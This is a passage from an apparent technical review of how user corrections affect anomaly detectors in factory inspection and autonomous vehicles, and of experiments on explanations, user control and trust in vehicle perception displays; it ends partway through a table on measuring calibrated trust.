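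In every category that got worse, accuracy on the reviewed images still rose because the bank now contained patches from those images. A driver who judges the detector by the daily commute would be misled in the same way. The alarms on that route would stop, but the detector might be getting worse on roads the driver seldom uses.

These experiments used a program instead of a person to review images. The program always gave the correct label, and it used the correct labels to select only images that the detector had misjudged. For toothbrushes, the detector needed about 13 reviews with the full training set, but a real inspector would also have had to check the correct alarms to find the false ones.

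### Why "that was a hazard" teaches so little

Users might also want to correct a miss. When the reviewer labelled an accepted image "defect", the program found the image's most isolated patch and deleted the five entries nearest to it, so that similar patches would score higher. On toothbrushes, correcting only false alarms produced the whole improvement of 14.6 points, while correcting only misses lowered the AUC by 1.3 points.

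The deletions often targeted the wrong place, because the most isolated patch wasn't always the one that had set the score. In a smaller test, Abbas and colleagues targeted the patch that had set the score, and the AUC fell from 81 to about 55. A missed defect lies close to normal entries in the bank, and deleting those entries made normal images look anomalous too. Storing defects in a second bank also failed, lowering the AUC for screws by 29.9 points compared with the standard method.

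This kind of detector learns much more easily from a user marking a scene as safe than from a user marking one as dangerous, so repeated corrections will mostly make it raise fewer alarms. Neither kind of correction will help it detect some faults. In one kind of defective cable, for example, two wires have swapped places, and every patch of the image looks normal by itself. A car driving on the wrong side of an ordinary road would pose the same difficulty.

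### How one correction spreads

A correction has to apply to similar scenes as well as the exact image corrected, because no two frames are identical, but the user can't see how far it spreads. For example, a detector might measure only visibility, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfectly clear). If its reference set contains examples at 0.9 and above, and it raises an alarm when a scene is more than 0.2 from the nearest example, then any visibility below 0.7 triggers the alarm.

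The car slows in fog at 0.5. The driver can still see well enough and clears the alarm, which adds 0.5 to the reference set. The detector now accepts everything within 0.2 of that example, down to 0.3. When the car later enters denser fog at 0.35, no alarm sounds, although the driver has never judged fog that thick. If the driver then clears an alarm at 0.29, the detector will accept anything down to 0.09, and two plausible corrections will have almost switched off the fog alarm.

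The novelty gate wouldn't prevent this. It rejects patches that the bank already covers, and dense fog passes because it is new.

A smaller radius for examples that users add would limit the spread. With a radius of 0.05, clearing fog at a visibility of 0.5 would admit only the range from 0.45 to 0.55. But thinner fog at 0.6 would still raise an alarm, which the driver would find absurd, and clearing each level separately would take many corrections. A better rule would accept fog at 0.5 and anything clearer, since higher visibility is safer. An engineer can write that rule for visibility, but the 1,536 numbers that describe a PatchCore patch have no labelled safe direction.

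Raising the threshold affects other detections differently than correcting by example does. To silence the alarm at 0.5, the driver would have to raise the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4. Fog at 0.35 would still trigger an alarm, but the detector would become less sensitive to debris, animals and everything else it measures.

With PatchCore, a correction would also apply everywhere in the image, because the memory bank doesn't store where each patch came from. If a driver cleared an alarm about a mattress leaning against a house, adding its patches to the bank would lower the anomaly score of a mattress in the lane.

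### Detectors that learn from analysts

Researchers have long used corrections to help analysts search large collections for rare cases. There, the detector only ranks candidates for a person to examine. Das, Wong and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection*, use an isolation forest, which splits data at random like the detector that Le and colleagues used to find rare driving scenes. Each split creates two regions, and a hundred trees of such splits create many overlapping regions. An example's score is:

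score = z · w

The list z has a 1 for every region that contains the example and a 0 for every other region, and w holds one weight per region, all equal at first. The analyst labels the highest-scoring example "anomaly" or "nominal" (normal), and the program adjusts the weights to push labelled anomalies above a cut-off, set at the top 3% of all scores, and labelled normal examples below it. An anomaly below the cut-off counts a hundred times as much as a normal example above it. Another term penalizes moving the weights far from their starting values, so one label can't change the detector drastically.

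The regions never change, so feedback can teach this detector which kinds of oddity matter but can't add a new feature such as visibility. Das and colleagues report that feedback helped a simulated analyst find anomalies faster on standard datasets, including medical and network data. *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Islam and colleagues, 2019) later extended the approach to streaming data, adding a test for changes in the data that determines when the program adapts.

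Astronomers have used the same approach with real experts. The SNAD team searched about 26.5 million records of how objects in the sky change in brightness over time. Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues (2026) report in *SNAD* that the experts inspected 2,100 candidates and found 104 that looked like exploding stars, 57 of which nobody had reported before. In an earlier search without expert feedback, 68% of the flagged objects were artefacts, such as processing errors.

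The SNAD team found that what counts as an anomaly depends on the expert and the task. For example, a specialist in exploding stars may overlook an oddity in a pulsating star that another specialist would spot at once. These experts could check each candidate against catalogues, images and fitted models before labelling it, and if they labelled it wrongly, they lost a discovery or some time. In an autonomous vehicle, a wrong label can remove a warning for everyone in the car.

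### Expert feedback in connected vehicles

*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (Weiß, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of feedback to vehicles, but not to their cameras. The system monitors seven computer services that run automated valet parking for four small ground vehicles at the University of Stuttgart, measuring each service's processor and memory use once a second. A learned program chooses one of seven detectors for each service based on the pattern of its measurements.

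A software update can suddenly change what is normal for these services. Three statistical tests look for such a change, and the system alerts an operator only if all three find one. The operator confirms or corrects the alarms and decides when to retrain the detector. During retraining, 60% of the examples come from after the update and 40% from before it, so that the detector still works under the old conditions.

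The system's F1 score was initially 0.69, while no single detector used for all the services exceeded 0.11. The system's score fell to 0.52 after a real software update. The three tests gave the same result about ten minutes after the update, and retraining raised the score to 0.65 on the new data, compared with 0.69 on the old data. As in the factory experiments, the feedback came from the correct labels, not from a person. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the recovery came from the labels and how much from retraining on newer data.

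The system treats every alarm as false during retraining unless the expert confirms it. Weiß and colleagues chose this rule so that only verified alarms would shape the detector and operators would not tire of false ones. The rule works if somebody reviews the alarms carefully, but it would be risky in a car, because a driver who ignored the screen would be training the detector to treat every alarm as false.

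### When the teacher is a passenger

An inspector can check an alarm by picking up the toothbrush and looking at it. But when a car slows in fog and nothing happens, the passenger can't tell whether the alarm was false or slowing down prevented a collision, because the outcome looks the same either way.

Suppose a car slows after 100 alarms, and 20 of them were warranted. The passenger sees the reason for only one of those 20, such as a cyclist emerging from the fog. A passenger who labels every alarm without a visible reason as false will label 99 that way, and 19 of those labels will be wrong. More effort wouldn't help much, because the passenger lacks the information needed to tell which alarms were warranted.

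Abbas and colleagues warn that a wrong "normal" label does the most damage to a small memory bank. One mislabelled image can add as many as 784 defective patches to a bank of 78. The same patches would make up about 6.5% of a bank at its upper limit of 12,000 entries, but even that figure may understate the danger, because the score depends only on the nine nearest entries. If the mislabelled image showed a mattress, the nearest entries to a second mattress would be patches from the first, however many images of empty road the bank held.

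Wrong labels would also undermine the threshold that Vishwakarma and colleagues set from feedback, because their estimate of the miss rate leaves out any hazard labelled "normal". If a detector misses 2% of 60 obvious hazards and 40% of 40 subtle ones, its true miss rate is 17.2%. But if the passenger recognises only the obvious hazards, the program will estimate a miss rate of 2%, and loosening the threshold further will appear safe.

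These errors tend to last because once a correction has silenced an alarm, similar scenes no longer prompt the passenger to reconsider. The method of Vishwakarma and colleagues avoids this by sending a random 20% of the accepted inputs to an expert. At one check a second, that would come to about 720 frames an hour, far more than a passenger would label. A car could instead save a small random sample for the manufacturer's engineers, who could compare the frames with the lidar data and with what the car encountered farther along the road.

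Abbas and colleagues suggest giving inspectors a way to pass on a doubtful case without changing the detector. A passenger could have a "not sure" button, or the car could wait to apply each label until someone qualified has checked it. The car should also record which patches each label added, so that an engineer who finds a mistake can remove only those patches. Labelling the next such scene a hazard probably wouldn't undo the mistake, because the factory detector learned little from corrected misses.

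Passengers know some things that engineers don't. A commuter may know that a valley on their route fills with fog on most autumn mornings, and can reliably report that the braking was too sharp or the alarm too loud. Those reports could justify recording more foggy drives or choosing a gentler fallback, but they would not justify silencing the alarm.

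## Do people use learned systems better when they can correct them?

In the experiments on correcting factory inspection and vehicle services, a program gave the feedback in place of a person. Most evidence about how real people use such control comes from experiments outside driving, in which they sorted messages, priced apartments or forecast exam results. None of the experiments below used an anomaly detector.

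### Correcting a message sorter

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) proposes explanatory debugging, a method in which a system explains each prediction and the user corrects the explanation. The prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball.

EluciDebug uses naive Bayes, a method based on counting words. For each folder c, it estimates how likely a word w is to appear:

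Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the messages already labelled for that folder. The extra count p, normally 1, keeps an unseen word from having a probability of zero. The sums run over all the words the program uses. To sort a message, the program multiplies the probabilities of its words and the folder's share of all labelled messages together for each folder, then picks the folder with the higher product.

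Suppose the program uses ten words, which together occur 90 times in each folder. "Ice" occurs three times under hockey and never under baseball. Its probability is 4/100 for hockey and 1/100 for baseball, so it counts four to one in favour of hockey.

The user sees this evidence as a word cloud. A word's size shows how strongly it counts, and its colour shows which folder it counts towards. A separate bar chart lists every word the program uses, and the user can add words, remove them or drag their bars. Dragging the hockey bar for "ice" upwards raises p. If p becomes 7, the probability for hockey rises to 10/106 and the word counts about nine to one towards hockey.

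The researchers gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make the program sort messages as accurately as possible. The program started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people used the full version, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages.

People with the full version labelled 47 messages on average and made about 61 changes to the words, while the comparison group labelled 182 messages. Each action improved the F1 score by 0.34% with the full version and by 0.16% without it, hence the claim that corrections were up to twice as efficient. The final F1 scores were 0.85 with the full version and 0.77 without it.

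When the researchers recalculated the results using every word in the labelled messages, the comparison group scored higher, at 0.94 to 0.87. It had supplied almost four times as many labels, which were more useful with the larger set of words. Correcting the reasons therefore helps most when labels are scarce, as they would be for a driver, who would need six months to label 182 alarms at one alarm a day.

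To measure understanding, the researchers asked everyone to explain how such a program would sort twelve short messages. The full version's users averaged 15.8 out of 24, 52% higher than the others' 10.4. Most of the gap came from words with no obvious link to the topic. However, only the full version's users could see a chart of the important words during the test, which may explain part of the gap. Most people in both groups did not understand that folder size also mattered, although the full version explained it.

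The two versions differed both in what people could see and in what they could change, so the experiment can't show whether inspection or adjustment produced the benefit.

### The design principles in a vehicle

Kulesza and colleagues set out seven principles, three for explanations and four for corrections. The table compares how EluciDebug applies these principles with what a vehicle would allow.

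| Principle | In EluciDebug | In a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Be sound: don't describe the system as simpler than it is | Word sizes come from the probabilities the program uses | Difficult if the detector compares long lists of unnamed numbers, easier if it compares named concepts |
| Be complete: leave out nothing important | A chart lists every word | A driver can read a list of sentences, but not a reference set of thousands of images |
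| Don't overwhelm | The program starts with only ten words | A driver has seconds on the road and minutes after parking |
| Be actionable: let users edit the explanation itself | Users drag the bars | A driver could edit sentences or reference frames, but a heat map offers nothing to edit |
| Be reversible | Users can undo any number of changes to the words | The car can restore the old detector, but can't undo a collision |
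| Always honour feedback | Labels and word changes alter the predictions at once | Risky, because a passenger often can't tell a false alarm from a warranted one |
| Show small changes | Arrows and shading mark predictions that have changed | The car can re-run stored frames to show which alarms would stop, but needs labelled hazards to show new misses |

The principle of always honouring feedback is the hardest to follow in a vehicle. Kulesza and colleagues base it partly on research into learning thermostats, whose owners stopped giving feedback when it seemed to have no effect. A car that holds a driver's label until an engineer has checked it could similarly discourage drivers. It could at least show them that the label is awaiting review and later report the outcome.

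EluciDebug also suits its task unusually well, because anyone can see that a message is about hockey, and most people can guess which words matter. A driver can see fog just as easily, but doesn't know how much of it the driving network can handle.

### A little control makes people choose an algorithm

People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes often refuse to use it, even after seeing that it makes smaller mistakes than people do. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could change its forecasts.

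The first experiment asked people to forecast the percentile ranks, from 1 to 100, of 20 real school students on a mathematics test. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They knew that a statistical model was available and was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, most groups had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. One group had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged if they chose it, while others could make limited changes. The second experiment asked people to rank American states by their number of departing air passengers, and the third used the school test again with tighter limits on changes.

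*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with a new task, forecasting hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. The model's forecasts were off by about 80 bicycles on average. The table shows how many people chose the model in each experiment.

| Task | No changes allowed | Limited changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| School test, in a laboratory | 32% | 76% (each forecast by up to 10 percentiles), 73% (any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts) |
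| Air passengers, online | 47% | 75% (each forecast by up to 5 ranks), 77% (any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts) |
| School test, online | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) |
| Bicycle rentals, online | 51% | 74% (up to 50 bicycles) |

The effect appeared in every experiment, and the size of the permitted change made little difference. In the third experiment, people who could move each forecast by at most 2 percentiles chose the model almost as often as those who could move it by up to 10. The people limited to 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by 1.33 on average.

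Control also made people more forgiving. In a fourth experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues had people make ten forecasts with a method the researchers had assigned, told them how large their errors had been, and let them choose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to change the model's forecasts, 30% now chose to use the model without changes. Among those who had been unable to change anything, only 12% did. The average errors in the second round were:

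- 17.9 percentiles for people who could adjust the model by up to 10
- 18.2 for people who used the model unchanged
- 20.3 for people who could adjust the model freely
- 24.5 for people who used only their own judgement

People picked these methods themselves, so some of the differences may come from differences between the people. Still, control seems to have improved accuracy mainly by getting more people to use the model, since their adjustments added little. Looser limits on adjustments could cancel this benefit. In the air-passenger task, people who could change ten forecasts by any amount chose the model far more often than those who could change none, but their forecasts were no more accurate.

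### Felt and effective control

Felt control is a person's belief that they can influence what a system does, while effective control is the influence they actually have. Letting people adjust a model's predictions by up to 2 percentiles gives them very little effective control when the model is typically wrong by 17.5 percentiles, but it raised the share who chose the model by 21 percentage points.

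Relying more on the model helped the forecasters because it was better than they were. The same effect would be harmful with a poor detector. For example, letting a driver make a minor adjustment to a detector that misses most hazards in fog may increase the driver's reliance on it without reducing the misses.

Controls that have no effect can even increase people's trust in a system. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues asked 180 people to assess a program that sorted emails about hockey and baseball. It got 15 of the 20 emails right. Some people saw the three words that had most influenced each decision, and others saw no explanation. In both groups, some could correct the program's answers, some could name words it should use, and some could do neither. The program did not use this feedback during the experiment. People knew this, but the researchers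 told them it would learn from their feedback afterwards.

Being able to give feedback reduced frustration and increased trust, while explanations increased frustration and reduced trust. People who suggested words trusted the program more than people who gave no feedback did, even though they rated it as less accurate. Feedback raised trust before the program had changed. Explanations calibrated trust better here, because they lowered it in a program that was wrong a quarter of the time.

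Some of that trust may have come from people correctly expecting their feedback to improve the program. When Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback after the experiment, accuracy on a separate set of emails rose from 76.5% to 83.6% with corrected answers and to 86.2% with suggested words. But 53% of the people who had given no feedback also expected the program to get an email right that it had previously got wrong. Several thought such programs improve just by being used. A driver might likewise assume that a car has learned from a false alarm when it has stored nothing.

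The researchers repeated the experiment with a program that got 18 of the 20 emails right. People were less frustrated this time, and neither explanations nor feedback had a clear overall effect on trust. But asking people to suggest words without showing them the program's own words lowered trust, compared with offering neither feedback nor explanations.

A survey can't show whether users actually control the detector or only feel that they do, because people report the same satisfaction in both cases. Researchers also need a technical test, such as the earlier one with fog and debris.

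### When explanations make errors harder to catch

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice when it is wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone received the same predictions, but only some people could see how the model calculated them, either from two features, such as floor area, or from eight.

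People who saw the simple two-feature calculation were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no better at following it when it was right. The model greatly overpriced a few unusual apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms. People who could see the calculation corrected these errors less than people who couldn't.

The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the last experiment, they showed some participants a short text pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage almost disappeared. People who saw the calculation also caught errors better in an experiment that asked for their own estimate before showing them the model.

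These results suggest that a simple alarm that draws attention to an unusual scene would work better than a display of how the detector works. But the researchers knew which apartments were unusual, whereas a real detector raises false alarms and misses some unusual scenes.

Explanations can mislead people even without overwhelming them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had 1,626 people judge beer or book reviews or answer logic questions, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People with advice did better than either people or the system alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve results compared with showing how confident the system was. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

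Bansal and colleagues also explain why earlier studies seemed more encouraging. The system in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often also made them more accurate. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the system's help, while the system alone spotted them 87.0% of the time.

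These findings are compatible with the email experiment, where explanations lowered trust, because the two experiments measured different things. The email reviewers rated a weak program as a whole, after seeing it highlight words that often seemed irrelevant. Bansal and colleagues measured whether people accepted individual answers, which a plausible reason could persuade them to do. A driver could therefore distrust a detector in general and still believe its explanation of a particular alarm.

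In the bicycle experiment, half the people saw graphs of how each feature affected the forecast. Of these, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues showed the graphs only once, before people chose, and did not check whether people had studied them. The average error was 109 bicycles with the graphs and 116 without, also not a significant difference. The researchers calculate that they would have needed 1,289 people to detect an effect that small reliably, so the experiment doesn't rule out a minor benefit.

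### What carries over to a vehicle

Having some control makes people more willing to use a system, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to autonomous vehicles. Forecasters chose the model before they began, with time to think, as a driver might choose settings in a parked car. The result in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* also held up seven years after publication, with a different task and new participants. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that in business forecasting, letting people choose a model and its settings can make them more satisfied and less inclined to alter its forecasts later. People often avoid the worst model, though they don't always pick the best one.

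The benefit to accuracy is much less certain, because a small adjustment can cause a larger error in an alarm than in a forecast. Moving a forecast by 2 percentiles can add at most 2 percentiles to its error. A detector either raises an alarm or stays silent, so a slight change in the threshold can remove a warning altogether. In the earlier example with bell curves, raising the threshold from 2 to 2.2 would reduce false alarms from 82 to 50 an hour but increase missed hazards from 16% to 21%. Restricting users to a narrow range of settings limits this harm but doesn't make it negligible.

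Most of the methods above take too long to use while the car is moving. EluciDebug's users had half an hour, and the people pricing apartments could take their time comparing the features. Asking drivers for their own judgement first, which seemed to help with the apartments, would use up the seconds they have to act.

Drivers also seldom learn whether an alarm was warranted. By contrast, the email reviewers could identify the right folder for about nine emails in ten, and the people pricing apartments practised on ten examples with the true prices. Explanations can't replace the missing feedback, because they normally accompany alarms. When a detector misses a hazard, nothing prompts the driver to look at the display.

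Remote operators may also overrule a detector to justify their jobs, for example if their employer counts interventions. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) uses a mathematical model to show that a worker might override a more accurate algorithm because never overriding it could make the job hard to justify. The paper also cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations.

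A bad adjustment in these experiments cost people at most a few dollars of their own bonus. A driver who silences a warning also endangers cyclists and pedestrians, who have no say in the setting. Experiments with small bonuses can't show whether the possibility of hurting someone would make drivers more cautious with the controls or more eager to have them.

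## Does showing what the vehicle perceives lead to well-founded trust?

Experiments with vehicle displays are closer to a driver's situation than tests with emails and apartment prices, but participants could only look at the display and couldn't correct the system behind it. The displays colour the road users that the car has detected, draw its planned path or show how certain it is. After people have seen a display, researchers usually ask how much they trust the car. A high rating doesn't show that this trust is well founded, because the car may be unreliable.

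### An uncertainty bar in snow

Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration*, put 59 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. One group saw bars that continuously showed how well the car could cope with the conditions. The other group had no such display. The bars affected trust, takeovers and attention differently:

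- Drivers with the bars trusted the car less.
- They took over faster when they had to.
- They spent more time looking at things other than the road.

Helldin and colleagues considered the lower trust a sign of better calibration, since the snow limited what the car could do. The other two results seem to contradict each other, but a likely explanation is that drivers used the bars to decide when to watch the road, turning to other things while the bars were high and looking back when they fell.

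Relying on the display works only if the bars fall before every failure. Researchers can arrange this in a simulator, but a real detector misses some hazards. A driver who had learned to look away whenever the display showed no warning might not notice the hazard or that the detector had missed it.

In *Automation Transparency*, another simulator study, drivers who were shown several levels of uncertainty adjusted where they looked according to the level and took over control more safely. However, the visual display increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks.

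### Colouring what the car detects

A bar shows how certain the car is but not what it is uncertain about. Researchers at Ulm University tried to show this with semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". They coloured vehicles blue, pedestrians and cyclists red, and road signs yellow, simulating a display on the windscreen. When the network is uncertain, the colours flicker, spill over an object's edges or disappear.

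In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) tested displays that colour the objects a vehicle perceives. The tests were online, with people who watched videos and imagined riding in the car. The researchers first used a simulation in which every object had the right colour, then real footage from Ulm, coloured by a network that made mistakes.

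In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) added two more displays. One used symbols above pedestrians to show whether the car predicted they would cross, and arrows to show where it predicted other vehicles would go. The other used arrows to mark the car's own planned path. The researchers divided 216 people into eight groups, one for each combination of the three displays, including no display.

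In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) drew predicted paths as lines that changed from blue to red as the predictions became less certain. In a simulation with 280 people, none of the twelve designs changed trust significantly compared with no display. The team then showed real footage to 238 people in four groups.

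The table gives the average trust ratings from the other experiments. The 2021 experiments used a different questionnaire from the later ones, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Experiment | Display | Trust without it | Trust with it | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colley and colleagues, 2021, simulation, 32 people | Coloured objects | 4.29 | 5.17 | No, but only just |
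| Colley and colleagues, 2021, real footage, 41 people | Coloured objects | 3.31 | 3.32 | No |
| Colley and colleagues, 2022, real footage, 216 people | Planned path | 3.54 | 3.11 | Yes |
| Colley and colleagues, 2023, real footage, 238 people | Planned path | 3.41 | 3.71 | Yes |

Colouring raised trust most when it was perfect, but even that increase could have been due to chance. With real footage, trust stayed the same, but situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around the car, rose from 16.6 to 21.0. Participants rated their own awareness, so the rise shows only that they felt better informed. One participant said the display had revealed "how bad the recognition still works", but on average people rated the car's detection higher when they could see it, including its mistakes.

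In the 2022 experiment, almost none of the displays scored significantly better on any measure than having no display. The prediction symbols increased mental effort from 9.9 to 12.4 on a scale of 1 to 20. They also reduced agreement with the statement that the car recognised all pedestrians perfectly in every situation, from 5.7 to 4.5 out of 7. Since no current network can do that, the lower rating was closer to the truth. But people who saw the symbols also rated the car's steering lower, although the drive was the same in every video. Colley and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a poor impression of one feature affects people's opinion of the rest.

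They also conclude that people who saw no display trusted the car too much. They reason that the participants had only a medium interest in automated driving and so probably knew little about how it works. This is weak evidence of overtrust, because the researchers measured neither the participants' knowledge nor the reliability of a complete car.

Showing the planned path lowered trust in the 2022 experiment and raised it in the 2023 experiment. The researchers drew the 2022 path by hand in a video editor, and a planning program calculated the 2023 path. The roads and the designs also differed, so it's unclear which differences explain the opposite results. The 2023 paper's abstract claims that showing other vehicles' predicted paths made people feel safer, but its results section reports no significant difference.

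Another result from 2023 shows that such ratings may depend little on the driving. People who saw only other vehicles' predicted paths rated the car's steering 6.0 out of 7, compared with 5.1 from people who saw no display. Both groups watched the same drive. The researchers had driven the car manually throughout to free its computers for recording, and calculated the paths afterwards.

### Three days of commuting

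All of these participants saw the car for a few minutes, whereas a commuter would see the same display every day. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to watch two eight-minute drives a day for three days. The videos followed one route through Ulm, towards work in the morning and home in the evening, and showed coloured objects and symbols for whether pedestrians would cross.

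Average trust rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, on a scale of 1 to 5. Perceived safety rose from 0.94 to 1.60, on a scale of −3 to +3. Mental workload and situation awareness did not change significantly.

Everyone saw the overlays, so there was no group without them. The experiment therefore shows that trust rose while people used the display, but not that the display caused the rise. People may have become used to the route, or felt reassured because no accident happened. They also all watched the videos in the same order, so the drives on the third day may simply have looked easier. Separating these causes would require a second group that watched the same drives without overlays:

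effect of the display = rise in trust with it − rise in trust without it

Jansen and colleagues measured only how much trust rose with the overlays, which was 0.49. If trust had risen by the same amount without the overlays, their effect on trust would be zero.

The ratings also suggest that some of people's expectations did not become more realistic. Agreement that the car recognised every pedestrian perfectly was higher after the first day, although the same network coloured the objects on all three days. Yet ten of the 25 people who wrote comments complained of errors, such as a statue marked as a person and people at a bus stop left unmarked. Nine found the colours and flickering distracting, and some wanted to adjust how much detail they saw.

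According to the paper's abstract, participants also wanted options for manual intervention. The paper quotes one such request, from a person who wanted to be able to take the wheel immediately. That would let the person override the car's driving but would not change how the car detects pedestrians.

### Displays on real roads

*Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users' Trust and Riding Comfort* (Xie, Wang and He, 2025), an experiment in real driverless taxis, did include rides without the display. The 16 participants, recruited in Guangzhou, China, had never ridden in a driverless car. Each took two rides of about half an hour in a commercial taxi. On one ride, a headrest screen showed the taxi's planned path and the road users and traffic lights it had detected. On the other, a cover hid this information. The researchers varied which ride came first.

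The screen had no significant effect on trust. Compared with their trust before the first ride, on a seven-point scale, people's average trust was:

- 0.55 higher after the first ride
- 0.38 higher before the second ride, at least three days later
- 0.59 higher after the second ride

Nearly all the lasting gain came from the first ride, whether or not the screen was visible. People also felt much more able to predict what the taxi would do after riding (a rise of 1.46 points), and the screen made no significant difference to this either. If one taxi ride can have this effect without a display, much of the rise that Jansen and colleagues measured could also have come from the rides themselves.

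Xie and colleagues tested only 16 people, so they could easily have missed a small effect. The passengers also had little reason to look at the display, because they had to watch documentaries and answer questions that affected their pay, and an experimenter reminded them to keep watching. The experiment therefore tested a display that passengers mostly ignored. This may be realistic for a taxi, but the results are weak evidence of how a display affects a driver who studies it.

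Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, showed passengers on real roads what the vehicle perceived, using mixed reality, which adds computer graphics to a person's view of the real world. This improved passengers' ratings of trust, safety and situation awareness without adding to their mental load. They also compared constant displays with displays that appeared only in risky situations. They suggest using an estimate of traffic risk to decide when to show the displays, particularly when passengers have too much information to take in.

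Longer experience doesn't always increase trust. Jansen and colleagues cite a simulator study by Large and others in which trust stayed stable over five consecutive days. Nor does a rise mean that people have learned how reliable the car is. Suppose one car has a dangerous failure on 1 ride in 1,000 and another on 1 ride in 100. After six rides, the share of passengers who have seen no failure would be:

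0.999⁶ = 99.4% for the first car

0.99⁶ = 94.1% for the second car

Almost everyone would have had the same uneventful rides in either car, although the second is ten times as dangerous. The best argument for showing what the vehicle perceives is that small mistakes, such as a pedestrian whose colour flickers on the display, are far more common than crashes and so could reveal a poor system sooner. That would help only if systems with more visible mistakes also had more dangerous failures, which none of these experiments tested.

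### Why the results conflict

The disagreement may come partly from how much a display shows about the cause of uncertainty. Jansen and colleagues suggest that the bars in Helldin's experiment lowered trust because they didn't show why the car was uncertain. They also cite work by Peintner and others in which bars and percentages lowered trust and made people slower to use the system.

But a simple display can also raise trust. Colley and colleagues' 2023 paper describes a study by Beller and others that showed drivers a human-like symbol when the automation reached its limits. Drivers who saw the symbol had more time to avoid a collision when they took over, and their awareness and trust were higher. The symbol gave no more explanation than a bar does. It may have worked better because it appeared only at those limits, while a permanent bar keeps reminding drivers that the car may fail.

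Trust also depends on whether people can check the display. In a study by Woide and others, which Jansen and colleagues summarise, a bird's-eye view of detected vehicles built trust only when people could compare it with the road. Showing vehicles that weren't there undermined trust. This fits the three-day experiment, whose participants liked the colouring of vehicles best and often criticised the flickering symbols above pedestrians. It may help explain why Kim and colleagues found a benefit where Xie and colleagues did not. Graphics over the road are easy to compare with it, while a passenger using a headrest screen has to look back and forth between the screen and the window.

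A planned path is also easy to check, because people can see within seconds whether the car follows it. Four of the people who commented in the three-day experiment wanted more information about what the car would do next. In *AR4CAD*, a simulator study with 18 people, Müller, Colley and colleagues (2022) found that trust depended strongly on seeing the car's decisions and other road users, and less on information about the location.

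However, passengers can check only what they can see. They can notice that a visible cyclist isn't highlighted in colour, but not that the car has missed one hidden by fog. They can't check anything while reading or asleep. Jansen, Colley, Pfeifer and Rukzio (2024) avoid this last problem by letting people upload their own road videos and watch them with detection and prediction overlays. With this approach, a driver could check at home how a network handles a familiar street, but would still need footage of the rare situations in which it fails.

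The largest source of confusion is what researchers count as success. In 2022, Colley and colleagues found that displays lowered ratings and concluded that they were suitable for calibrating trust, because people had trusted the car too much. They drew a similar conclusion in 2023 about a display that raised trust, calling it suitable for calibrating expectations. Either interpretation could be right, but without a measure of the car's reliability, no result could have counted against the display.

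People's comfort is an even less reliable sign of well-founded trust. *Feedback Strategies for Crowded Intersections in Automated Traffic* describes an online experiment in which 226 people watched an automated car cross a busy junction. Participants felt most comfortable when the display hid the other traffic that might endanger them. A manufacturer that chose a display by its comfort ratings would therefore choose the one that hid the most.

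*Explainable Automation* (2020) reports interviews with 56 people who watched driving videos, rated their trust and selected the objects that a display should mark. The less they trusted the car in a situation, the more feedback they wanted. So if people choose their own display, someone who trusts a poor system too much would be the least likely to turn on one that could reveal its mistakes.

### How to measure calibrated trust

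Calibration is how well trust matches reliability, so an experiment on it has to vary reliability as well as the display. Colley and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2023 paper, writing that researchers would first have to define a measure of the automation's capability and then compare different levels of capability.

The simplest such experiment has four groups. Some people ride with a reliable detector and some with an unreliable one, and half of each group has the display. The effect on calibration is:

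G = (T_good − T_poor with the display) − (T_good − T_poor without it)

T_good is the average trust in the reliable detector, and T_poor is the average trust in the unreliable one. A positive G means the display helps people tell the two apart. The table shows invented results for two displays.

| Display | Trust in reliable detector | Trust in unreliable detector | Difference | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
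| None | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.1 | not applicable |
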